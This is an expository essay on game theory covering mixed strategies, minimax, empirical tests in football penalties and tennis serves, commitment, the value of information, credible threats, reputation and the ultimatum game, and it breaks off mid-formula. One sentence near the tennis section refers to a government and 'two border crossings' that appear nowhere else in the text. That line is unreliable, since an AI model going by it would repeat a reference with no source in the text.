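Randomising has no benefit in a passive environment. Suppose a farmer expects to earn 100 from wheat and 80 from barley. If he tosses a fair coin to choose between them, he can expect 90, and no other odds would take him above 100, because an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. Some deterministic choice is therefore always among the best. The same is true against an opponent whose strategy stays fixed. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026), which models the contest between pitcher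 and batter, includes a lemma that whatever mixed strategy one player uses, the other has a *pure* (deterministic) strategy that does as well as any mixed one.

The argument assumes that the opponent's probabilities stay the same whichever strategy the agent adopts. In matching pennies, an agent who always plays the same side loses every round once her opponent works this out, but if she tosses a fair coin, she earns 0 on average even if he knows she is tossing it. Her mixture therefore earns more than either of its actions would alone, which the farmer's mixture could never do. Against any given reply, her mixture still earns the average of what its actions earn, but the opponent's reply now depends on her mixture.

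### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a *value*, v. The agent has a mixed strategy that earns her at least v on average, whatever the opponent does. The opponent has one that holds her to v at most, whatever she does. If p is her mixed strategy, q is his, and u(p, q) is her average payoff, then

max_p min_q u(p, q) = min_q max_p u(p, q) = v.

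On the left, the agent chooses her mixture first and the opponent picks the reply that hurts her most. On the right, he chooses first to minimise the maximum she can reach, which gives the theorem its name. If the players couldn't randomise, whoever showed their coin first in matching pennies would lose, so the left side would be −1 and the right side 1. Randomising makes both sides 0. *Markov chain entropy games and the geometry of their Nash equilibria* (2023) describes a game in which the same equality holds and notes that, as a result, a player gains nothing by moving second or by knowing the other's strategy. This assumes that the opponent may know her probabilities but can't predict how a particular toss will land.

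### How the opponent's payoffs set the mix

Suppose the agent now wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and the opponent pays the extra.

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays heads** | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent plays tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Because the prize for heads is bigger, she should play heads less than half the time. Let p be the probability that she plays heads. If he plays heads, she averages 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. If he plays tails, she averages −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. He will choose whichever leaves her with less, so she does best to make the two equal, which happens at p = 1/3. She then averages 1/3 whatever he does. If she used a fair coin, he could hold her average to 0 by playing tails. The same calculation from his side shows that he should also play heads a third of the time.

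Suppose a bystander pays the extra 2 instead. The agent's payoffs are the same as in the table, but the opponent loses only 1 when both play heads. The game is no longer zero-sum, though it still has one equilibrium. He again wins or loses 1 in every cell, so he has no reason to favour one side only if she plays heads half the time, and in equilibrium she goes back to doing so. He still plays heads a third of the time, because her payoffs have not changed.

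Her prize is the same in both versions, yet she plays heads a third of the time in one and half the time in the other. In an equilibrium where both players mix, each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent, so those probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. If the bystander made her prize even larger, her play would stay the same and her opponent would play heads less often.

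### A poker game with one bet

Bluffing in poker works similarly. Suppose the pot is 1. The agent is equally likely to hold a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only she knows which. She can check (decline to bet) or bet 1. If she checks, the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, the opponent can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by putting in 1 of his own, in which case the better hand takes everything.

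A winning hand earns her 1 if she checks, 1 if she bets and he folds, and 2 if she bets and he calls, so she should always bet it. A losing hand earns 0 if she checks. If she bets it, which is a bluff, she gains 1 if he folds and loses 1 if he calls. Her average over all hands depends on how often she bluffs and how often he calls:

| | Opponent never calls | Opponent calls half the time | Opponent always calls |
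|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent never bluffs** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Agent bluffs with half her losing hands** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Agent bluffs with all her losing hands** | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

She averages 0.5 if she never bluffs, because an opponent who knows this folds whenever she bets, and also if she always bluffs, because he then always calls. If she bluffs with half her losing hands, one bet in three is a bluff. When he calls, he wins 2 a third of the time and loses 1 otherwise, so he averages zero whether he calls or folds. He should call half the time, because her bluffs then win as often as they lose. At this equilibrium, she averages 0.75.

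At equilibrium, a losing hand earns 0 on average whether or not she bluffs with it. A winning hand earns 1.5, compared with the 1 it would earn if he always folded. Her overall average therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75 entirely because he sometimes calls when she has a winning hand, and he does so only because she sometimes bluffs. A losing hand considered on its own gives her no reason to bluff. She bluffs because, if she never did, he would fold whenever she bet a winning hand. If he responded to her bluffing by never calling, her bluffs would always win the pot and she would still average 0.75.

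### Why keep to the mix?

In the middle column of the table, where the opponent calls half the time, all three of her strategies earn 0.75, so if she is confident that he is playing his equilibrium strategy, she has no reason to play hers. The same is true of mixed equilibria in general, because players mix only between actions that earn the same and would lose nothing by always picking one of them. Kadane and Larkey's player, who forecasts the opponent's move and chooses the best action against it, never needs to randomise. In Crooked Timber's *Game Theory on the Spot* (2004), a sceptic about equilibria calls the equilibrium option only a "not altogether ridiculous heuristic" for repeated zero-sum games.

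Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained mixing as a form of concealment. The agent bluffs half the time because the opponent could exploit any other frequency if he discovered it, even though changing the frequency would not lower her expected payoff against his present strategy. This explanation is convincing when he can watch her play or study her record, but less so in a single game between strangers. Even then, if there were a good argument for always bluffing, he might think of it too and call.

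Other game theorists interpret the mix as a description of the opponent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent bluffs with a losing hand only if its highest card is red. An opponent who can't see her cards and doesn't know this rule can only say that she bluffs half the time. Harsanyi made this idea precise in 1973 by supposing that each player's payoffs include a small amount that the other can't observe. In the poker game, the agent might enjoy or dislike bluffing, with the feeling equally likely to be worth anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and the opponent might feel the same way about calling. If he calls half the time, a bluff earns her 0 plus the value of that feeling, so she bluffs when she enjoys it, which is half the time. Likewise, he calls when he enjoys calling, which is also half the time. Both players have a definite reason for every choice, yet they bluff and call at the equilibrium frequencies.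 Harsanyi showed that in nearly all games such frequencies approach those of a mixed equilibrium as the private amounts shrink.

The two interpretations lead to different advice. A player who needs concealment should use a reliable random device, while one whose reasons are invisible to the opponent can act on them. But both interpretations predict the same observable behaviour. All the actions a player uses should succeed equally often, and in a repeated game, earlier choices should not help predict the next one. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly in sport.

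### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football is close to a zero-sum game with simultaneous moves. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper can't wait to see where it is going. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied 1,417 penalties from 1995 to 2000, mainly in Spain, Italy and England. Most kickers shoot better to one side, which he calls their natural side. He counted the rare shots down the middle as natural-side shots, since players told him that they found the two equally natural. The kickers scored at these rates:

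| | Keeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Keeper dives to kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to weaker side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kick to natural side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

Solving this game the same way as the coin game shows that kickers should choose their weaker side 38.5% of the time; they actually chose it 40.0% of the time. Goalkeepers should dive to that side 42.0% of the time, and did so 42.3% of the time.

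Palacios-Huerta also tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least 30 penalties. At a significance level of 5%, where a test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis one time in twenty, he rejected equal success rates for three of the 42 players, when chance alone would produce about two. He also found that players' choices did not depend on their previous ones. Opponents would have had a good chance of noticing such a pattern, since professionals commonly keep written records of each other's penalties.

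The tests of individual players are not very sensitive, though. One kicker scored 93% of the time on one side and 80% on the other, a gap that chance could easily produce in only 30 kicks. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, add that the analysis treats a kicker's various opponents as a single goalkeeper.

Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) had earlier studied 459 penalties from the top French and Italian leagues. Most of the kickers had taken too few to test individually, so the researchers worked out which predictions should still hold when penalties by different players are pooled. One was that kickers should aim for the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there, and they did. In Palacios-Huerta's data, kickers aimed for the centre 7.5% of the time and goalkeepers stayed there 1.7% of the time. As Gauriot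 and colleagues report, the prediction of equal success rates did slightly less well. Among 27 kickers with at least five penalties, the 2002 study rejected it for five at the 10% level, while chance alone would produce 2.7 rejections.

*Game Plan* (2020) repeated Palacios-Huerta's analysis on 12,399 more recent penalties and corroborated several of his results. But how well players seem to play depends on which options the analyst includes. *Stop Guessing* (2025) adds the options for goalkeepers to dive late and for kickers to wait and see what the goalkeeper does. In this larger game, goalkeepers should dive late 87.1% of the time, but they did so only 38.5% of the time. Kickers should never decide in advance to shoot down the middle, but they did so on 11.5% of their kicks. Some of the gap may reflect ability rather than bad strategy, because not every goalkeeper can make a late dive work.

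### Tennis serves

Tennis provides many more observations of the same two players. Walker and Wooders's *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001) analysed about 3,000 serves from ten famous men's matches and found no significant difference overall between the server's success when serving left and when serving right, though players switched direction too often to be choosing at random. The sample was too small to be conclusive. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) notes that 29 of the 40 comparisons in the 2001 study showed a difference of 5% or more, but only two were statistically significant.

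Gauriot and colleagues later analysed 465,262 serves from over 3,000 matches, recorded by a ball-tracking system between 2005 and 2009. They illustrate the theory with an invented game in which the server wins the following share of points:

| | Receiver guards left | Receiver guards right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve right** | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver guards left two times in three, the server wins 65% of points with either serve. So when a server wins equally often in both directions, that is evidence that the *receiver* is mixing correctly.

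Male receivers passed this test almost perfectly. On first serves from one side of the court, for example, servers won 65.0% of points when serving left and 64.7% when serving right. The result for women was less clear. Gauriot and colleagues ran the test 10,000 times because it has a random element. On women's first serves, it rejected equal success rates in 45% of the runs. When they divided the women by ranking, the higher-ranked receivers fitted the theory and the lower-ranked ones clearly did not. The researchers suggest that a man who guards the wrong side too often loses so many points to fast serves that he never reaches the top tournaments, whereas a woman can make up for the same weakness later in the rally.

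Male and female tennis players both switched serve direction too often for their serves to be random. A man who serves to each side equally often overall will serve right only 42% of the time immediately after serving right, and a woman only 34% of the time. A receiver who noticed this could exploit it. However, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) argues that such patterns can occur at equilibrium if repeating a serve makes it easier to hit or easier to return, since the payoffs then depend on the previous serve.

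Anderson and colleagues nevertheless reject the hypothesis of equilibrium play in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface they examined. They include serves aimed at the receiver's body and measure the chance of winning a whole service game rather than a point. Measuring whole games makes small errors easier to detect, because their effects accumulate over many points. Raising a server's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%.

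*Minimax Under Pressure* reaches a similar verdict by comparing important points with the rest for ten of the best male servers. Their success rates differed between serve directions, and they used their best serves more on the important points. John McEnroe did something similar in the 1980 Wimbledon final. From the left side of the court, he served to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time, which looks well mixed, but he did so only 20% of the time at 30–40, when he was one point from losing the game. By the end of a long tie-break, Borg was moving across to cover his backhand before McEnroe had served. Even so, saving a serve for important points could be sensible if it becomes less effective with use. Each serve would then affect later points, and a theory that treats every point as a separate game would give the wrong advice.

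### In the laboratory

Ordinary people do much worse. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, 25 pairs of players each played 105 rounds of a game with four cards. The equilibrium was to play the joker with probability 0.4 and each of the other cards with probability 0.2. When Gauriot and colleagues applied their tennis test to the results, it rejected the hypothesis of equal success rates every time. It did so with only 5,250 decisions, compared with over 150,000 serves by women, so the players' departures from equilibrium must have been large. Psychologists have also found that people trying to produce a random sequence tend to alternate too much, as the tennis players did.

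It is unclear whether skill at mixing carries over from sport to unfamiliar games. *Experientia Docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) reported that professionals played very close to equilibrium in a laboratory game with the same structure as one they face in their sport, while students did not. But as Gauriot and colleagues recount, Levitt, List and Reiley could not replicate the finding, and Wooders has argued that the original data do not fit equilibrium play. Players may not need to be professionals to mix well on a real pitch. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field* (Sentana, 2025), junior footballers took penalties repeatedly against the same opponents, and the results were consistent with the theory.

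### What minimax play gives up

Many opponents are predictable, and a player who sticks to the equilibrium may earn less against them than she could. In the poker game, bluffing with half her losing hands earns the agent 0.75 against any opponent. She could earn 1 by always bluffing against an opponent who never calls, or by never bluffing against one who always calls. Her equilibrium strategy protects her from being exploited, but it doesn't earn her more when her opponent calls too often or too rarely.

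Equilibrium play profits from the other player's errors when they involve actions outside the equilibrium mix. For example, against an opponent who calls half the time, the agent's winning hands earn an average of 1.5 each if she bets them but only 1 each if she checks. If she checked them, he would gain the difference without changing his strategy. But he would gain nothing extra if she bluffed too much or too little.

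To exploit a weakness, a player has to accept some risk. If the agent always bluffs, she earns 0.25 more than the equilibrium amount against an opponent who never calls and 0.25 less against one who always calls. If she is sure he does one or the other, she should take that risk only if she thinks he is more likely never to call. Designers of poker programs face the same trade-off. In the invented tennis game, a receiver who guards left 80% of the time raises the server's chance of winning the point by serving right from 65% to 68%. But if the server always serves right, the receiver may start guarding that side, and the server's chance could then fall as low as 49%.

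The gains in real tennis could be much larger. Anderson and colleagues estimate that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing his serves better, and that Djokovic could go from 83% to 93.7% against Nadal. These figures assume that the receiver keeps behaving as he did against the old mixture of serves. The government wrongly made the same assumption with the two border crossings. Anderson and colleagues do not recommend the strategies that produce these gains, because the strategies are deterministic and a receiver would eventually learn them. They also calculated mixed strategies that gain less but are harder to detect, and say the ultimate test would be a field experiment.

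## Why give up options, avoid information or prepare threats that are never used?

A player who mixes her actions well loses nothing if her opponent discovers the mixture. In some games she does better still by making sure that he knows her strategy and that she can't change it. She may even pay to remove one of her own options, which would be pointless for someone without an opponent. A farmer who gains the option of planting a third crop is no worse off, because he can still plant the other two. A free weather forecast can't hurt him either, because he can ignore it. His harvest doesn't depend on what he would have done if it had snowed in July. These points may not hold when an opponent adjusts to the player's options, knowledge or plans.

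### Removing the better action

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the following game to show the advantage of commitment. The agent's payoff comes first.

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Agent plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns the agent 1 more than Down whatever the opponent does. The opponent knows this, so he expects her to play Up and plays Left, and each of them gets 1. Now suppose she makes Up impossible and he sees her do it. With only Down left for her, he gets 1 from playing Right and nothing from playing Left, so he plays Right and she gets 2. She has doubled her payoff by giving up the action that was better against both of his moves.

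Merely announcing that she will play Down wouldn't work. If he believed her and played Right, she could then play Up and get 3, so he has no reason to believe her. Conitzer therefore requires that the commitment be absolute and that the other player see it before he moves.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the *leader*, commits to a choice and the other, the *follower*, responds to it. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets of this kind in 1934. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, in equilibrium each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm can commit to making 6 units, the other's best response is to make 3. The price falls to 3, the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. The leader gains only because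 the follower cuts back. If the follower had still made 4 units, the leader would have earned only 12.

### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment central to the theory of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a person's power to constrain an opponent can depend on the power to bind himself. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house that the owner would sell for anything above $16,000, and both know this. Any price in between would suit both, so neither has an obvious reason to give way. Suppose the buyer now makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to settle for about $16,000, and the buyer never has to pay the $5,000.

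Schelling described several less formal ways to gain the same advantage by giving up the freedom to back down later. A negotiator can make a public promise that would be humiliating to break, or a union can send a representative who has no authority to accept less than a certain wage. An extortionist can employ a collector who enjoys violence, because victims will then expect him to carry out threats that a calculating person would drop.

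### Committing to a mixture

The agent in Conitzer's game can earn more than 2 if she can commit to probabilities instead of a single action. Suppose she commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Right earns the opponent 0.51 on average and Left earns him 0.49, so he still plays Right. Her average payoff is then 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, and she can bring it as close to 2.5 as she likes by moving the probabilities closer to one half.

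He must see the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If she tossed a coin and then committed to the result, he would play Left after Up and Right after Down, and she would average 1.5. Conitzer points out that randomising over which action to commit to is never better than committing to the best single action.

To find the best mixture, she can consider each of the opponent's replies in turn. He plays Left only if the probability of Up, p, is at least one half, and her payoff is then p, which is at most 1. He plays Right only if p is at most one half, and her payoff is then 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which reaches 2.5 at p = 1/2. The second payoff is higher, so she chooses that mixture. Finding the best mixture for each reply is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently, so the method also works in large two-player games. By contrast, nobody knows an efficient method for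 finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, and computer scientists generally doubt that one exists.

At exactly one half the opponent is indifferent, and the figure of 2.5 assumes that he chooses Right. This convention, that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, defines a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, which *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) calls the most widely used solution concept for such games. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) calls the leader's payoff under this convention the "Highest Leader Payoff". The convention seems harmless if the leader can shift slightly towards Down, since that gives the opponent a reason to choose Right. But a slight shift towards Up greatly reduces her payoff. If she plays Up with probability 0.51, he plays Left and she gets 0.51.

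A leader who optimises also depends on her beliefs about the follower's payoffs, which he may be able to influence. Suppose he convinces her that Left against Up is worth 9 to him instead of 1. She will conclude that he plays Right only if she plays Down at least 90% of the time, and will commit to doing so. She still gets 2.1, which is better than 1, but his true average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

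Committing to a single action can do harm even when the leader knows the follower's payoffs. Committing to rock in rock-paper-scissors, for example, lets the opponent win by playing paper. Committing to each action with probability one third does no harm, because in a zero-sum game the best mixture to commit to is the minimax strategy. Conitzer reports that in two-player games generally, the best mixed commitment earns the leader at least as much as any Nash equilibrium, if the follower breaks ties in her favour.

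### Security patrols

A security force usually can't guard everything at once, and people planning an attack can watch its routine for weeks. Suppose one patrol covers two airport terminals. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at the large terminal and 1 at the small one, and he gains nothing if the patrol is there. If the patrol always guards the large terminal, he attacks the small one and gains 1. If it chooses a terminal at random each day, with a 75% chance of choosing the large one, he can expect 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 at the large terminal and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 at the small one. Any other split would let him expect more than 0.75 at one of the terminals.

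Conitzer cites several uses of this theory, including programs that schedule security at Los Angeles airport and patrols for the United States Coast Guard. He also reports a result of Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) on *security games*, in which an attacker picks a target and each side cares only about which target is attacked and whether it is defended. Under a minor assumption about how resources can cover targets, every optimal commitment for the defender is also an equilibrium strategy in the version where the attacker sees nothing. A defender who doesn't know whether anyone is watching can therefore use the same schedule in either case.

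The evidence that these programs prevent attacks is indirect, because attacks are rare with or without them. In 2012, Bo An, Eric Shieh and colleagues evaluated the Coast Guard's program and compared its schedules with those made by human planners. A team playing attackers also judged that the patrols deterred attacks better than before. This judgement is useful, but it is still a forecast of what real attackers would do. Fare inspection on trains is easier to test because evasion is common, although the rate at which inspectors catch people does not by itself show how many others decided to buy a ticket.

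### When free information does harm

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower a lone decision-maker's expected payoff. Suppose a farmer thinks a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely. Wheat earns him 10 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, while barley earns 6 in either. Without a forecast he should plant barley and earn 6. With a perfect forecast he would plant wheat before wet summers and barley before dry ones, and average 8. In general,

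E[ max_a E(u(a) | e) ] ≥ max_a E(u(a)),

where a is an action, u(a) is its payoff and e is what the observation reveals. On the left, he chooses the best action for each possible observation and averages the results. On the right, he has to use one action throughout. He could do that on the left too, by ignoring what he learned, so the left side can't be smaller.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as Good stated it and examines the proof's assumptions. The proof requires that observing not affect what determines whether each action succeeds. Reading a forecast doesn't affect the rain, but an opponent who knows that the agent has looked may choose differently.

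*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a card game from Bassan and colleagues that shows how this can hurt the agent. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The agent names a colour, and then the opponent, who has heard her, names one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, whether or not it is right. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

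If neither has seen the card, the opponent should name the other colour, because a 50% chance of $6 is better than a sure $2. Each player then expects $3. Now suppose the agent sees the card first and the opponent knows it. If he copies her, she gets $2 whichever colour she named. If he contradicts her, she gets $6 if she told the truth and nothing if she lied. She therefore has no reason to lie, so he copies her, and each gets $2. Seeing the card leaves her $1 worse off, even though she paid nothing to look. Promising to ignore the card wouldn't help, since he would have no reason to believe her.

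The effect depends on who is informed:

| Who is known to have seen the card | Agent's expected payoff | Opponent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Agent only | $2 | $2 |
| Opponent only | $1 | $4 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |

The opponent benefits from seeing the card when the agent hasn't, even though she knows he has seen it, because she has to speak first and can't respond to him. He copies her when she is right and contradicts her when she is wrong.

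If the agent had looked in secret, she would have gained, because an opponent who thought she was guessing would contradict her and she would collect $6 every time. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues on similar grounds that the usual comparison between the equilibria of two separate games is a mistake, because changing what a player knows also changes what everyone else knows about her. Neyman instead places both situations inside one larger game and shows that a player who alone receives better information can't be worse off in equilibrium.

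In the card game, one can do this by letting q be the probability the opponent assigns to the agent having looked. If she tells the truth when she knows it and guesses otherwise, she is wrong with probability (1 − q)/2. Contradicting her earns him an average of 6 × (1 − q)/2 = 3(1 − q) dollars, and copying her earns him $2. He should contradict her if q is below one third and copy her if it is above. When he contradicts her, she gets $6 if she has looked and an average of $3 if she hasn't. When he copies her, she gets $2 either way. So for any given q, looking never hurts her, but a rise in q from below one third to above it does.

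Neyman's theorem is therefore compatible with the loss in the table. It also implies that she should avoid being known to have looked. If someone offers to show her the card in front of her opponent, she should let him see her turn away. She would pay up to a dollar for a blindfold. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies how much power this gives an informed outsider, called a "maven". The maven can change which outcome is the players' only equilibrium without playing, by choosing what to reveal and to whom.

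The firm that follows in a Stackelberg market has the same problem. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) points out that this market differs from one where firms choose at the same time only because the follower sees the leader's output. With the figures above, seeing it costs the follower 7, since it earns 9 instead of 16. The follower would like to keep making 4 units regardless, but once the leader has made 6, it earns more by making 3. The paper proves that information can hurt a player in nearly every game, unless something restricts how the game's details may change. Schelling gave a more everyday example, in which being out of contact can help because a kidnapper can't threaten someone he can't reach.

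Zero-sum games are an exception. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that more information can't hurt a player in a broad class of them. A minimax strategy guarantees its average payoff even against an opponent who knows the strategy, so a player who learns something new can always go back to the strategy she would have used without it, whether or not her opponent believes she will.

It may be wise for a player with private information to make little use of it. If codebreakers act on every message they intercept, the enemy will realise that the code is broken and change it. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) tested this in the laboratory with repeated zero-sum games in which one player had private information. As the theory predicts, the information never hurt the players who held it. But they failed to ignore it completely in games where ignoring it was the best strategy.

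### Threats in situations that never arise

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 3 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | 0 |

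In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant stays out. The second is also a Nash equilibrium because the entrant would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent gains nothing by changing a reply it never has to make.

However, an entrant that thinks ahead should doubt the plan, because once it has entered, fighting earns the incumbent 0 and accommodating earns it 1. A threat is *credible* if the player would want to carry it out if the occasion arose, and this one isn't.

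In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard that excludes such threats. A *subgame* is the part of a game that remains after some point, provided that everyone knows what has happened up to then. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if the players' strategies are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the strategies prevent from arising. An analyst can find one in a game like this by working backwards. The incumbent moves last and does better by accommodating, so the entrant would get 1 by entering and 0 by staying out, and it enters.

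The incumbent can make its threat credible by making accommodation worse for itself. Suppose it signs a public contract to pay a third party 2 if it ever shares the market. Accommodating would now earn it 1 − 2 = −1, so it would rather fight and earn 0. The entrant therefore stays out, and the incumbent keeps its 3 without paying anything. Lowering its own payoff in a situation that doesn't arise has raised its actual payoff from 1 to 3. A record of the market would contain no price war and no penalty, even though the entrant stayed out because of what would have happened if it had entered.

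### The chain-store paradox

A threat might also become credible because the incumbent has other markets to protect. In "The Chain Store Paradox" (1978), Selten imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns and a possible rival in each. The rivals decide in turn whether to enter, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to deter the rest.

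Working backwards from the last town leads to a different conclusion. In the twentieth town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain will accommodate. Fighting in the nineteenth town can't change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain will accommodate in the nineteenth too. The same argument applies to every earlier town. The rivals can work this out, so all 20 enter, and with the payoffs above the chain earns 20. If fighting the first two rivals deterred the next 15, and the chain accommodated the last three, it would earn 15 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 48.

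Selten accepted that the backward argument was logically correct but said he would fight early entrants if he were running the chain, which is why he called it a paradox. He suggested that people reason at several levels and don't always follow the most sophisticated one. Another possible weakness is that the argument depends on an assumption about how rivals would interpret a fight, even though it implies that a fight could never happen.

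### How a small doubt creates a reputation

In 1982 two papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt about the chain's preferences can restore deterrence. Suppose the rivals think there is a small probability p that the chain is "tough", meaning that it prefers fighting to accommodating. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because fighting may keep later rivals unsure whether it is tough, whereas accommodating even once would show them all that it isn't.

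With the payoffs in the table, a rival stays out if it thinks the probability of a fight is above 1/2. In the last town only a tough chain would fight, so the rival stays out if p is above 1/2. With two towns left, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight, since giving up 1 now may save it 2 in the final town. Suppose p is below 1/2. If an ordinary chain always fought in the first of these towns, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If an ordinary chain never fought there, the last rival would take a fight as proof that the chain was tough and stay out, so an ordinary chain would want to fight. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain fights just often enough that, after a fight, the last rival thinks the chain is equally likely to be tough or ordinary.

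By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the total probability of a fight must then be p divided by 1/2, or 2p. With two towns left, the rival stays out if 2p is more than 1/2, so p has to exceed only 1/4. With three towns left the threshold is 1/8, and with n towns left it is (1/2)ⁿ.

Suppose the rivals think there is one chance in a thousand that the chain is tough. That is just above 1/1,024, the figure for ten remaining towns, so the first eleven rivals stay out and entry begins in the twelfth town, when nine are left. An ordinary chain earns 33 from the first eleven towns without a fight, compared with 11 if everyone were certain that it was ordinary.

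The model explains why a rational firm would guard a reputation, and why the reputation should weaken as the end of the game approaches. But its result depends on the rivals suspecting that the chain might enjoy fighting. If they suspected some other oddity, the chain would have a reason to imitate that instead. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that, in long repeated games, the right small doubt can support almost any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee for themselves. An analyst therefore needs evidence about which doubts people have. In a laboratory version of the chain-store game, Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin (1994) found incumbents fighting early entrants to deter later ones.

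### Threats that leave something to chance

Reputation helps less when carrying out the threat would be a catastrophe for both sides. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a dispute. The first would lose 20 by giving way and the second would lose 10, while each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the first country threatens to start a war unless the second gives way, the second can reply that nobody would accept a loss of 1,000 to avoid a loss of 20.

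Schelling's solution was a threat that leaves something to chance. The first country takes a step, such as moving troops into a disputed area, that might lead to war without anyone deciding to start one. If the step carries a 1.5% risk of war, each side's expected loss is 15. That is less than the 20 the first country would lose by giving way, so it can credibly take the step. It is more than the 10 the second country would lose by giving way, so the second would rather give way. Schelling compared this to a person in a rowing boat who wants a companion to row. Nobody believes a threat to capsize the boat and drown them both, but rocking it so that it might capsize is more persuasive.

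In this example the country with more at stake wins because it can tolerate a risk of up to 2%, while its rival can tolerate only 1%. Each has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares, and each may misjudge the other. The risk also has to be real, because a government that kept complete control of events would again be making a threat that nobody believed.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling discussed the small Western garrison in Berlin during the Cold War. It could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but an attack would have killed American soldiers and made it hard for the United States to stay out of the war that followed. He also distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from doing something, from *compellence*, which aims to make them do something. A state making a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely for the opponent to move, whereas a compellent threat needs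 a deadline.

It is hard to tell from the historical record whether a deterrent worked. If no attack came, the threat may have prevented one, or the opponent may never have intended to attack. So a defender who has never had to carry out a threat can't conclude that the threat was unnecessary.

### Why do people turn down free money?

Experiments can test threats that would leave the person who carries them out worse off. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. If both care only about their own money, the responder should accept any positive amount, so a threat to reject a low offer isn't credible. The proposer, knowing this, should offer the smallest positive amount.

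People have behaved very differently from this prediction ever since Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first such experiment in 1982. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined the results of 37 papers in 2004. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders typically reject offers below 20% about half the time. Behaviour varies with culture. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, the average offer ranged from 26% to 58%.

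Proposers are at least partly strategic. People give less in the *dictator game*, where the other person can't reject the offer. Christoph Engel's 2011 survey of such experiments found an average gift of about 28%. The gap between 28% and 40% suggests that proposers offer more because they correctly expect responders to punish low offers.

Responders' motives are more controversial. One explanation is that they simply dislike unfair outcomes. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed that a person who receives x while someone else receives a larger amount y values the result at

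x − α(y − x),

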